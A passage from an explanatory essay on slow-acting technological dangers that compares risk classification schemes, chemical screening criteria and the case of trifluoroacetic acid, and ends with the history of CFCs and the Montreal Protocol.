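| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | None needed | Some uses of genetic engineering | Improve precaution |
| Pandora's Box | Uncertain | Uncertain | High persistency | Persistent organic pollutants | Provide substitutes |
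| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Climate change caused by people | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low | High mobilization | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust |

### Cassandra

The Cassandra class contains risks with a high probability, severe damage and a long interval between cause and effect. It is named after the Trojan prophetess who correctly foretold the Greeks' victory but was not taken seriously by her fellow citizens. Klinke and Renn give climate change and the loss of biological diversity as examples.

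They call the class a paradox because the probability and the damage are both known yet cause little dismay. If the same damage came quickly, regulators would certainly intervene. The delay creates a false impression of safety. It also lets people believe someone will find a remedy in time, which can serve as an excuse for doing nothing.

This belief is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who expects a cheap cure for a disease within ten years might accept a small risk of developing the disease in thirty. The argument is weaker for a persistent substance, because continued use adds to the amount that a future remedy will have to deal with, and it fails if the damage is irreversible.

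The danger is already understood, so the recommended strategy focuses on willingness to act. According to the Bundesregierung, the council wanted states to bind themselves through collective commitments and international conventions, and to support global institutions that plan for the long term, including a new United Nations Risk Assessment Panel. It also wanted governments to inform the public about the consequences of inaction. To reduce the risks, the council suggested limits on quantities, substitutes and possibly tradable permits.

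Quantity limits suit accumulating harms because they restrict how much is added each year, before anyone suffers. But they are hard to defend in the early years, when voters bear the costs and the number of victims still reflects past exposure.

The class depends on researchers knowing, before a harm appears, that it is both probable and severe. They need a well-tested theory or a close precedent to know this, and for many slow dangers they have neither at first.

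### Pandora's Box

The risk class called Pandora's Box covers risks whose effects are widespread, lasting and irreversible. It is named after the box of evils in Greek myth, which did no harm until it was opened. The leading examples are industrial chemicals, including the pesticide DDT and substances that disrupt hormones. Researchers often don't know what effects such a substance will have, or only suspect them.

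The council recommended that industry develop substitutes, that long-lived substances with unknown effects be used only in limited areas to contain any harm, and that users rely on a variety of substances and processes to spread the risk.

In the stock model, dividing use among several substances can keep each stock below the level that does harm. The persistent substance in the earlier example, with additions of 10 units a year, was heading toward a stock of 1,000 and did harm above 300. If people divided the same use equally among five substances that were just as persistent, each stock would level off at 200 and none would reach the threshold. This works only if the substances do not add to one another's effects. Using five substances also raises the chance that at least one is dangerous even in tiny amounts. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being that dangerous, the chance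 that at least one was would be 41 per cent.

Confinement also has limits. A factory can keep a solid coating inside a sealed machine and recover it when the machine wears out, but it cannot contain or recover a propellant that customers spray into the air.

A lasting pollutant can move from Pandora's Box to Cassandra once researchers establish that it will probably cause severe harm in twenty years. The substance is the same and the harm is still delayed, but it is no longer uncertain. The move resembles the one from Bostrom's Type 0, where the harm comes from bad luck, to his Type 2b, where it comes from a failure to coordinate. The council then recommends commitments between states instead of substitutes and containment.

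### Where the German scheme is weak

Climate change appears in several classes. In Klinke and Renn's table, the "greenhouse effect" is an example of Pythia, while climate change caused by people is an example of Cassandra. They explain that gradual warming belongs to Cassandra, while sudden changes, such as self-reinforcing warming or instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet, belong to Pythia because neither their probability nor their damage can yet be estimated. Bundesregierung puts a possible collapse of the Gulf Stream under Cyclops.

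This is defensible if the classes sort particular kinds of damage, each with its own evidence, but it is less convenient for anyone deciding about a technology. A power station emits the same CO2 in all three cases, yet its owner would find three different main strategies in the table.

Incentives are a larger omission. No criterion records who gains by continuing a dangerous activity, or whether anyone could stop it alone. Two pollutants might get the same scores even if one comes from a single state-owned factory and the other from a billion kitchen stoves. The mobilization criterion covers resentment over who bears the risk, but a slow harm that everyone causes may provoke no protest.

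The council did consider incentives in its remedies. It proposed extending strict liability, under which polluters pay for damage even without fault. Insurers would then hire experts to assess the risks and charge higher premiums for dangerous activities, and an activity that nobody would insure might never begin. The federal government agreed that wider liability could help. However, liability is a weaker deterrent for slow harms, because a company that sells a chemical in 1960 may no longer exist when its customers fall ill in 2000. The liability funds that WBGU also recommended could pay some of these victims if someone collected the money early enough.

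Klinke and Renn also excluded damage with a probability of almost one. They reasoned that severe damage this likely is plainly unacceptable and rare among technological hazards. But a slow-acting vulnerability leads to catastrophe by default. The probability of that catastrophe may look low in any single year but approach one over a century of continued use, so whether the scheme covers it depends on the period the analyst chooses.

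### Slow build-up and late attention

*Preparing for Future Catastrophes* (2013), from the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based organization that studies how governments and companies handle risk, examines slow-developing catastrophic risks through the behaviour of systems. It is most concerned with cases where gradual change ends in an abrupt shift past a tipping point, as when snow builds up on a roof until it collapses.

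Such a shift can also be hard to reverse. For example, fertilizer from farms washes into a lake for decades while the water stays clear, until one summer algae take over and most of the fish die. Halving the fertilizer the next year may not clear the water, because nutrients in the mud continue to feed the algae. The solvent that kills one worker for each year of use would fit this category poorly, because its harm rises steadily and has no tipping point.

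Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard come closer to explaining why societies let harm accumulate. They define a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space. Precursor events foreshadow it, the attention it receives varies, and authorities address it only partly or insufficiently.

On their account, a creeping crisis has no obvious starting point, and its early signs are easy to treat as separate problems. For example, a patient in Lisbon might die of an infection that a common antibiotic used to cure, and three months later the same might happen in a care home in Oslo. Each institution would hold an inquiry, improve its hygiene and close the file. Both inquiries might be competent, but neither would have the job of adding up the cases. Meanwhile, officials have floods, strikes and elections to deal with, so in any given week they have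 a good reason to postpone work on the slow problem.

A creeping crisis differs from the Cassandra class, in which people disbelieve or ignore a warning because the damage is far in the future. In a creeping crisis, people may accept the warning and even respond to it. For example, a minister may fund a campaign against the overuse of antibiotics that is far too small to stop the drugs from becoming less effective.

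The definition of a creeping crisis includes inadequate action, so an observer has to judge the response before applying the term. If two countries faced the same contaminated aquifer and one neglected it, only that country would have a creeping crisis. The concept is therefore better suited to studying how authorities fail than to ranking dangers in advance.

### Existential risk: whimpers and boring apocalypses

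Writers on existential risk classify dangers by their outcome. Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy has four categories. In a "bang", a relatively sudden disaster wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life. In a "crunch", humanity survives in some form but permanently loses the chance to reach "posthumanity", a stage with capacities far beyond today's. In a "shriek", a posthuman world emerges, but it is only a narrow fraction of what would have been possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

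"Whimper" applies only to a civilization far more advanced than ours, though the name suggests slow harm in general. In the evolutionary case, beings that spend all their effort on work and reproduction might slowly outcompete those that also make art or enjoy one another's company. Ecological destruction is an example of a crunch. The taxonomy has no separate category for delayed harm, so a pollutant that ruined civilization for good would be a crunch whether it took five years or two hundred.

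Liu and colleagues want the field to study slower paths to collapse as well, which they call "boring apocalypses". They cite research on past societies suggesting that collapse can be protracted and arise from complex interactions, and that even small outside shocks can destabilize a vulnerable system. Their formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, where exposure is the contact between the other two. For example, flimsy buildings make earthquakes a danger only to a city in an earthquake zone.

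For example, farmers around the world increasingly grow the same few staple crops in uniform fields. This may do no visible damage for decades, and food may even become cheaper. The hazard would be a new crop disease, which could arrive in a single season, but the vulnerability to it would have grown over years of ordinary, profitable farming.

Liu and colleagues give four origins for such weaknesses, three of which correspond to legal concepts. Failure to act, such as not building an asteroid defence system, is omission. Misguided action resembles negligence. Deliberate design corresponds to intention, as when an intelligence service finds a flaw in critical software and leaves it open to use in later attacks. Weaknesses from omission or negligence can be in equipment, institutions or culture. Public distrust that undermines a disaster response, for example, is a cultural weakness.

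People can reduce a vulnerability before they know which hazard will threaten them, for instance by growing more varieties of wheat. Liu and colleagues also warn against simple technical fixes, because a government that adopts one may then neglect slower, costlier reforms, and because some fixes create new vulnerabilities. For example, if states cooled the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, even a temporary interruption in the spraying could do great damage.

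The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody has a scale for any of the factors it multiplies. It also leaves out the rate of change. It would list both the lack of an asteroid defence and dependence on a few crops as vulnerabilities, although the first is about as dangerous this year as last and the second can deepen every season.

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Shahar Avin and colleagues break disasters down into the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and the failures of prevention and mitigation. Critical systems range from the body's cells and organs to ecosystems and human societies. Harm may spread through natural systems such as the atmosphere, human networks such as trade, or things that copy themselves, such as viruses.

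This method can reveal a weak point shared by disasters with quite different origins. Volcanic ash and a wheat fungus would both threaten the food supply, so emergency food production would help against either. The method would also describe a slow case and a fast one identically. Ash that blocks sunlight within weeks and a pollutant that dims it over eighty years would damage the same crops through the same atmosphere, but in the slow case farmers might have time to change what they grow.

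### Complexity as the source of danger

All these schemes can accommodate a particular cause of harm, such as a pollutant or a disease. Klinke and Renn's later paper, *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006), addresses risks that are harder to isolate. It describes systemic risks as complex, uncertain and ambiguous, with effects that spread beyond the area where the harm begins. In the fragile world hypothesis, a certain kind of complexity is itself the source of risk.

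*Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), which presents an earlier version of that hypothesis, uses farming to show how fragility builds up. Efficient farming once needed an iron mine, a blacksmith and draught animals. A modern farm depends on satellite navigation, specialized computer chips, financial markets that help it get loans, and remote computers that analyse its data. If those computers failed, a maize farmer might not know which fields to water, and a nearby dairy farm might run short of feed because its supply software had stopped working.

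Going back can be impossible even if every part once worked without the others. Manheim imagines two communication protocols that have each come to need the other to start. Engineers first set up the network with older versions that could start independently. If the whole network shut down, they would have to send the old versions to every site, but sending them would require a working network. They could mail them instead if the postal service did not depend on the same network.

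Manheim calls the fragility that builds up unseen while firms prevent small breakdowns a "complexity overhang". He formally claims that if technological development continues indefinitely, ever smaller shocks will be able to cause complete collapse, and the probability of such a shock will approach certainty. His argument is weakest in moving from collapse to extinction. He concedes that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total loss of food supplies, but answers that the collapse would be gradual enough to cause shortages, that the world is too interconnected for such groups to stay hidden, and that others would fight them for what they had. Each part of this answer is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is that every group would fall.

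The hypothesis describes how resilience erodes, so it applies poorly to a danger that can cause harm without a shock. It also lacks a measure of complexity that would show how close a society is to the point of no return. Some new technologies reduce fragility. For example, computer systems that share work among many machines keep running when some of the machines fail.

### One chemical under seven schemes

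Suppose that manufacturers everywhere coat food packaging with a compound that repels water and grease. The compound hardly breaks down, and researchers find it in rain and in human blood on every continent. Animal experiments give reason to suspect that twenty years of exposure weakens the immune system, but nobody has shown this in people.

| Scheme | Place of the compound | What could change the answer |
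|---|---|---|
| WBGU | Pandora's Box | Evidence that severe, delayed harm is probable would make it a Cassandra risk |
| International Risk Governance Council | Unclear | A tipping point would make it a slow-developing catastrophic risk |
| Boin and colleagues | A creeping crisis, if authorities do too little | A prompt and sufficient response |
| Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy | Probably none | A permanent loss of humanity's potential would make it a crunch |
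| Liu and colleagues | A hazard that also creates a vulnerability | Better protection of people against infection |
| Avin and colleagues | A threat to the human body, spread by air, water and trade | Discovery that it also damages ecosystems |
| Manheim | Outside the hypothesis | Dependence of the food supply on the coating |

The German classification depends most on what is known about the compound. Before anyone had a well-founded suspicion of harm, the compound would belong to none of the six classes. The council wanted operators and regulators to respond to such unknown risks with cautious development, research and an early-warning system. If researchers could estimate the worst possible damage but not its probability, the compound might belong to Cyclops, where Bundesregierung also places carcinogens in low doses. The main task is research for Cyclops risks, finding a substitute for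 Pandora's Box risks, and long-term commitment by states for Cassandra risks. A regulator could spend years choosing a class while the compound kept accumulating.

The frameworks divide differently on severity. If the compound shortened the average human life by two years, the total loss of life would be enormous, and the German criteria would cover its extent, ubiquity and delay. Bostrom's 2002 taxonomy would not include it, because civilization would continue and could still recover. His 2019 types would include the compound only if the harm were large enough to devastate civilization.

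Liu and colleagues' formula reveals an effect that the others could easily miss. A weakened immune system is an injury that also makes every later epidemic worse. If the coating caused a new influenza to kill two people in a hundred instead of one, it would be responsible for half the deaths, but doctors would record them all as influenza. Avin and colleagues' scheme could include both the compound and the virus as threats to the body, although an analyst would still have to notice the connection between them.

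The schemes also lead to different remedies. Someone who thought of the compound only as a poison would want to ban it immediately. Manheim's argument gives a reason to check first what depends on it. If food companies had scrapped the machines that packed food without the coating, a sudden ban could leave shops empty. A substitute, which the council prefers, would avoid that danger but takes time to develop. If it takes ten years, the stock of the compound, which hardly breaks down, will keep growing in the meantime.

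## Can a slow-acting danger be identified before its harm appears?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, it has spread so far that changing it is slow and expensive. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". His example was the car. In 1908 people could still have changed its design and use easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution that millions of cars would cause.

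A slow-acting danger is hard to identify early partly because a young technology is still changing. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects become evident only as firms turn it into products, sell them widely and build other activities around them. Slow harms may stay hidden for decades after the product is in wide use, but lock-in, the growing difficulty of changing or abandoning the technology, develops as quickly as usual.

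*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that the problem is not a true dilemma. Collingridge wrote only that control is difficult and often impossible. Knowledge of a technology and the difficulty of changing it both increase gradually, so there may be some years in which people know enough to act and still can. People can also learn some things earlier than others. A chemist can measure how fast a new molecule breaks down before it goes on sale, even if nobody can predict its effects in fifty years. Early identification therefore depends on how well the properties people can measure at the start predict later harm.

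### Three conditions for a planetary threat

Environmental chemists have worked on this problem in connection with "planetary boundaries", a set of limits on human disturbance of the Earth that researchers proposed in 2009. One of the boundaries was for chemical pollution, but it had no clear definition. Linn Persson and colleagues replied in 2013 that there is no single boundary for chemicals, as a summary by SEI, the Stockholm Environment Institute, explains. Many different chemicals could each threaten the planet in their own way. To do so, a chemical must meet three conditions at once:

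1. It disrupts a vital Earth-system process, and people do not know that it does.
2. Nobody discovers the disruption until its effects are global or bound to become so.
3. The effects are hard to reverse, because people cannot readily reduce the level of pollution.

A factory spill that kills the fish in one river fails the second condition because people notice it while it is still local. A pollutant that rain washes out of the air within days fails the third.

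The first condition is hard to apply in advance because it requires an effect that nobody knows about. An investigator can confirm it only by discovering the effect, which is then no longer unknown. The full list therefore works best in hindsight, though an investigator can judge the third condition beforehand and make a reasonable guess at the second.

In *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014) turned the conditions into something closer to a screening method. They worked out scenarios in which a chemical could meet each condition, then profiled the kind of chemical that would fit each scenario. The profiles cover what kind of effect the chemical has and how the environment is exposed to it.

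Suppose a gas spreads evenly through the world's air before it does any visible damage. Researchers would have no clean region to compare with a polluted one, so they might well miss the effect until it was global. A gas could pose this danger if it lasts for years and travels far. Chemists can estimate both properties from a molecule's structure, so a regulator can rank thousands of substances without waiting for harm. Persistent substances that travel in water have a similar profile.

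MacLeod and colleagues thought that ranking chemicals against some of the profiles was feasible, though with considerable uncertainty. The hardest part was ranking them by their potential to cause effects that nobody yet knows about. They therefore recommended ranking chemicals by exposure and, separately, monitoring the natural processes that keep the Earth system working. Monitoring can reveal a disturbance whose cause nobody suspected, though it doesn't identify that cause. It also detects a disturbance only after it has begun, and if the cause is a persistent substance, much of the harm can no longer be avoided by then.

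### What the legal tests measure

Existing law relies on narrower tests. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent organic pollutants that came into force in 2004, lists its screening criteria in Annex D. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has a category for substances that are "very persistent and very bioaccumulative". The two laws set almost the same numerical limits for persistence and bioaccumulation.

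| Property | Stockholm Convention, Annex D | REACH category |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in water | Over 2 months | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in sediment | Over 6 months | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 6 months | Over 180 days |
| Bioaccumulation in aquatic species | Factor over 5,000 or, without such data, log Kow over 5 | Factor over 5,000 |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-lives. The bioaccumulation factor compares the concentration in an animal with that in the surrounding water. Log Kow measures how a substance divides between water and octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat. A value of 5 means the concentration in octanol is 100,000 times that in water. The Convention also requires evidence that the chemical travels long distances and does harm.

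The limits for persistence are quite low. Only about 1.5 per cent of a substance with a half-life of 60 days is left after a year. Even the "short-lived" substance in the earlier stock model, with a half-life of three years, would count as very persistent. Chemicals that last for years are therefore in the same category as chemicals that last for centuries, although the second group can build up to far higher levels.

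The larger gap is that the Annex D criteria would exclude CFC-12, once a common refrigerant and spray propellant, because it does not concentrate in fish. Its log Kow is only about 2.2, which means octanol holds roughly 150 times as much of it as water does. CFC-12 easily meets the requirement for long-distance travel, and it is extremely stable in the lower atmosphere. The half-life limits do not cover air, so an assessor would probably have to use a clause in Annex D that accepts other evidence of persistence. REACH requires both persistence and bioaccumulation, so CFC-12 would fall outside its category too.

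An assessor who didn't know about the ozone problem would also have struggled to show that CFCs were harmful. Manufacturers had introduced them as safer replacements for refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone in the stratosphere, which no feeding study on rats could have revealed.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Convention, since another treaty already covered CFCs when governments adopted the Convention. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026) explain in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* that two largely separate groups of scientists studied global pollutants. One group studied gases in the atmosphere, and the other studied substances such as DDT and PCBs, which build up in animals. The Convention's numerical limits reflect the properties of the second kind of pollutant. Bioaccumulation became a criterion because people in the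 1990s were worried about top predators. A bioaccumulation limit is good at identifying chemicals that act like DDT, but it can miss chemicals that cause harm in other ways.

Persistence is a more general warning sign, because it lengthens exposure whatever the harm turns out to be. Scheringer and colleagues cite a 1972 warning by the biochemist P. Goldman that compounds containing carbon-fluorine bonds "pose at least a potential threat to the environment". He based it on the stability of these bonds and the compounds' growing use. Two years later, chemists proposed that CFCs, which contain such bonds, destroy ozone, a harm Goldman had not predicted.

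### How much caution does persistence justify?

Scheringer and colleagues conclude that industry should avoid persistent chemicals wherever possible, even those that do not seem particularly toxic. One of their reasons is that toxicity can take a long time to establish. PFOA, a compound long used to make non-stick coatings, was officially identified as a human carcinogen in 2024, 75 years after it came onto the market.

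Such a rule would also catch many harmless substances. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 chemicals are planetary threats, and a screen finds 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 509 chemicals, of which fewer than 2 per cent would be real threats. Nobody knows the true proportions, but when dangerous chemicals are rare, even a good screen produces mostly false alarms. Requiring further tests on 509 chemicals is affordable, but banning them all might remove some that hospitals or water companies need.

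Researchers on planetary boundaries disagree about how far to take this caution. In 2022, Persson and colleagues argued that humanity had already crossed the boundary for "novel entities", a category that includes synthetic chemicals and plastics, because production was growing faster than anyone could assess or monitor it. Kunnas (2022), in *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary*", objected that this measures society's capacity to screen chemicals rather than a limit in nature. He still thought humanity had probably crossed the real limit, wherever it lay.

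Other researchers later set the boundary at zero, so that no release of a substance would count as safe until scientists had fully characterized it. Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, reject this limit as unattainable, and as undesirable because societies depend on many of these substances. A limit of zero also does not help regulators decide which chemicals to deal with first.

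Jahnke and colleagues would instead measure how much industry produces and throws away, how much accumulates in the environment, and what damage results. Production figures offer the best chance of prevention but are the weakest evidence of harm, and damage figures are the reverse. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, but measuring accumulation adds a useful middle stage. If a chemical's production doubles and it starts to appear in Arctic ice, a regulator has grounds to demand long-term tests before anyone has found an injury.

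### Trifluoroacetic acid

Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) is at about this middle stage. It is a small, very stable molecule that forms when certain refrigerants, pesticides and medicines break down. In *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)* (2024), Arp, Gredelj and colleagues argue that it meets all three of Persson's conditions.

Arp and colleagues present strong evidence that TFA is accumulating. Rain and snow deposited 22 to 30 tonnes of it a year on Germany in 1995 and 1996, and 68 to 98 tonnes in 2019. In Arctic ice, researchers found little or none in layers from before 1989, but 0.15 micrograms per litre in a layer from 2017. More TFA is likely to accumulate because a refrigerant called HFO-1234yf, which does little to warm the climate, turns entirely into TFA in the air. Arp and colleagues cite an estimate that it produced 6,900 tonnes of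 TFA in the EU in 2020 and could produce up to 47,650 tonnes a year by 2050. In the stock model, emissions from this source (E) could rise nearly sevenfold while the removal rate (d) is close to zero.

TFA also appears to meet the third condition, poor reversibility. Reverse osmosis can remove it from water, but the process is too expensive, energy-intensive and wasteful to treat the world's groundwater, typically losing half the water it treats. Burning the concentrated residue may release fluoroform, a greenhouse gas 14,800 times as potent as CO2 over a century.

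For the second condition, Arp and colleagues reason that TFA is already everywhere, so any effect would be global by the time anyone discovered it. This is plausible for a subtle effect that takes decades to develop. However, river water near a factory in southern France contained up to 7,500 micrograms of TFA per litre, thousands of times the usual level. If TFA harms ecosystems at high concentrations, researchers have a good chance of seeing the damage first in such heavily polluted places.

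The case is weakest on the first condition. Arp and colleagues point out that concentrations in some places exceed safety thresholds, and that TFA may have effects nobody has looked for. But exceeding a threshold in a river does not amount to disrupting a vital Earth-system process, and any chemical might have unknown effects. Scheringer and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the TFA paper, restate Persson's first condition to include harm to human health. TFA could meet that version more easily.

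Safety thresholds for the same substance can differ widely, and two for TFA differ by a factor of more than 4,600. One team took the lowest concentration at which a study had found no effect on algae, 120 micrograms per litre, and divided it by 1,000 because data were scarce, which gave a threshold of 0.12 micrograms per litre. The EU registration file used a different result for algae, 5,600 micrograms per litre, to set a threshold of 560 for fresh water. Almost all recent averages for rivers and lakes are above the lower threshold, while only a few extreme readings exceed the higher one.

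Some scientists had argued before 2024 that the risk was small. A UN Environment Programme panel reported in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate* (2020) that aquatic species typically show no effect from TFA below 10,000 micrograms per litre, whereas the median concentration in German rain was 0.21. The panel's 2021 update also said that levels were well below toxic thresholds, and listed natural sources of TFA. Arp and colleagues dispute the natural sources, citing research concluding that only human emissions can explain the recent rise. A later review, *The Effects of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA) in Humans*, describes the acute toxicity of environmental levels as very low, but notes that researchers have not studied in detail how the human body handles it.

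Arp and colleagues also answer two other papers that call the risk negligible. These compare a projected ocean concentration of 0.2 micrograms per litre in 2100 with 2,500 micrograms per litre, a level that had no effect on one species of alga. That 12,500-fold margin is reassuring about algae in the sea, but the margin on land is much smaller. In long-term tests on crops, the highest soil concentration that did no harm was 0.83 milligrams per kilogram, and background levels are already close to that. The tests are also short for a substance that organisms will be exposed to all their lives: 90 days for rats, 36 for crops and 21 for water fleas.

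Regulators have begun to treat TFA more strictly. In 2020 Germany set a guideline of 60 micrograms per litre for drinking water, with a target of 10. The Netherlands derived an indicative value of 2.2 micrograms per litre in 2023. In 2025 German authorities submitted a proposal to classify TFA under EU law as toxic to reproduction, very persistent and very mobile. The evidence of reproductive toxicity includes harm to rabbit embryos. Classification would not itself ban TFA. In February 2026 Scheringer and colleagues still described TFA as "possibly" toxic for reproduction.

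The "very mobile" category covers substances that the older tests miss. TFA counts as non-bioaccumulative, as CFC-12 would, because the standard measure is based on aquatic animals. But plants take up TFA with water and cannot get rid of it. Near one Chinese fluorochemical site, its concentration in plants was on average 13,000 times that in their surroundings.

The definition of a chemical group can decide whether water is legal to drink. The UN panel's *Changes in tropospheric air quality related to the protection of stratospheric ozone* (2023) notes that the European Chemicals Agency proposed to count TFA as a PFAS, while others wanted to exclude it. EU rules limit all PFASs together in drinking water to 0.5 micrograms per litre. Environmental groups found more TFA than that in 79 per cent of their samples of European surface water and groundwater. If TFA counts as a PFAS, much of this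 water would need treatment before people could legally drink it. Excluding TFA would remove most of the legal problem without changing how much TFA is in the water.

### Mapping technologies in advance

All these methods begin with a substance that somebody has already made. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies before anyone invents them, so that people can leave them uninvented. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that Bostrom treats invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn. He suggests that researchers instead build a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that shows which inventions each one requires and makes possible. They would then mark the dangers on each branch.

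Ćirković suggests combining existing forecasting methods, including expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulation. Researchers have already used such a combination to rank technologies in the aerospace industry. He also draws on "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that are possible under known physics but that nobody can yet build.

He anticipates the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He replies that a car has tens of thousands of parts, yet a good mechanic can find the fault by using a simplified picture of what the main groups of parts do. He adds that the burden of proof lies with the sceptic, because experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine.

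Neither reply is fully convincing for slow harms. The mechanic can draw on thousands of similar cars that have already broken down, while researchers have only one industrial civilization to study. Some claims that something was impossible have proved wrong, but people remember those errors better than the many forecasts that never came true. Ćirković concedes that the greatest threats may work through society and culture, where prediction is even harder.

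A map of inventions would also leave out much of what makes a technology harmful over time. If engineers had drawn one in the 1920s, they could have marked a stable, non-flammable refrigerant as a desirable goal and correctly listed the machines it would make possible. The danger came from a reaction in the stratosphere, which the map would have omitted because it is not a technology. To show such dangers, researchers would have to add the relevant chemistry, biology and economics, and they could not add effects that nobody yet knew about.

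A modest map could still help governments anticipate lock-in by showing which industries would come to depend on a new material and which substitutes they would abandon. Publishing it would also carry little risk, because few people would set out to cause a harm that takes fifty years of ordinary trade to develop. A map of easily made weapons, by contrast, would help anyone who wanted to destroy civilization choose one.

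### A six-point checklist

The following checklist combines Persson's conditions, Bostrom's attention to incentives and scale, and the WBGU's criteria of delay and reversibility. It is not an established test. A technology has to meet all six points to count as a slow-acting vulnerability.

| Point | Can people judge it beforehand? | TFA |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ordinary use | Partly | Yes, through refrigerants, pesticides and medicines |
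| Accumulating or delayed harm | Accumulation often, delayed harm rarely | It accumulates, but lasting harm is unproven |
| Late detection | Partly | Likely for subtle effects |
| Slow or impossible reversal | Usually, for chemicals | Yes |
| Incentives to continue | Mostly | Yes |
| Catastrophic scale | Rarely | Not shown |

If a technology releases a substance, the easiest thing to judge early is whether the harm can be reversed, because laboratory tests and models can show how long the substance will last and where it will go. No comparable test exists for a technology that wears down trust or skills. A government can record that schools have stopped teaching a skill, but it can only guess how long recovery would take.

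Incentives are also fairly easy to see from the start. Regulators can find out who profits from a product, what a substitute would cost and whether one country would lose by giving it up alone. Future use is harder to predict, because a compound first used in a few hundred satellites may later prove ideal for raincoats.

People can estimate the risk of late detection by asking what would reveal a problem. The risk is high if the substance spreads evenly, the suspected illness is already common, or nobody keeps records of exposure. But people may not know that an effect has a long latency, and a test that ends after 90 days cannot rule out an effect that takes twenty years to appear.

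Catastrophic scale is the hardest point to establish, but investigators can sometimes rule it out. If the compound is only ever used in those few hundred satellites, there will never be enough of it to harm the whole population. Once it is widely used, investigators would have to know every serious effect to rule out catastrophe, and they do not. They can therefore use the first five points to identify technologies that deserve close watching, but not to show that disaster is the default outcome.

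While regulators wait for proof of the sixth point, industry may become dependent on the chemical. Regulators can prevent some of this dependence at low cost. Scheringer and colleagues give the example of chrome plating, which gives off a mist that factories suppress with PFOS, one of the persistent compounds described earlier. Factories that keep the plating bath under reduced pressure do not need PFOS. They also suggest ending uses that hardly matter, such as stain-proofing clothes that do not need it. Such measures weaken the incentive to keep using a chemical, and regulators can take them before they know how much damage it would do.

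## What do CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos show?

Experts gave credible warnings about CFCs, leaded petrol and asbestos long before governments ended the use of any of them. For CFCs, thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty that first limited them worldwide. For leaded petrol and asbestos, the delay was most of a century, even in rich countries.

The best-known collection of such histories is *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Its closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, explains that the agency asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators did about it. The volume dates the first warning to 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs. A second volume, published in 2013, includes a chapter on lead in petrol by Herbert Needleman and David Gee.

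### CFCs: from a theory to a treaty

A team led by the engineer Thomas Midgley developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928, and manufacturers began selling them in the early 1930s. After the Second World War, CFCs also went into spray cans, foams and air conditioners. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and colleagues reported finding one of them, CFC-11, in the air over the whole length of the Atlantic, but they saw no conceivable hazard in it.

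Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked where the gas would eventually go. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), they argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so the molecules drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet (UV) light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms that absorbs much of the sun's UV radiation:

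Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first takes an oxygen atom from ozone. It then loses that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with ozone again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way before it ends up in a less reactive compound.

The warning led the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden to ban most CFC spray cans within a few years, but other uses grew, and by the mid-1980s world production was back to about its 1974 level. Many people doubted the theory because nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone.

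Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had ozone readings from Halley Bay, Antarctica, going back to the 1950s. They reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica* (1985) that the October average had fallen by about a third. Nobody had predicted this, as models of the time showed ozone declining by a few per cent over many decades, mostly at much greater heights.

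The models had left out the effect of extreme cold. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone once sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but they could not foresee where the damage would first appear, or how fast.

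The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole that month. Their measurements showed ozone vanishing where reactive chlorine was abundant, but this evidence settled the cause only after the negotiations. The treaty was precautionary in that governments acted before the cause was settled, although they knew that something alarming was happening. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in industrial countries in 1996 and in developing countries in 2010.

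### The world without controls

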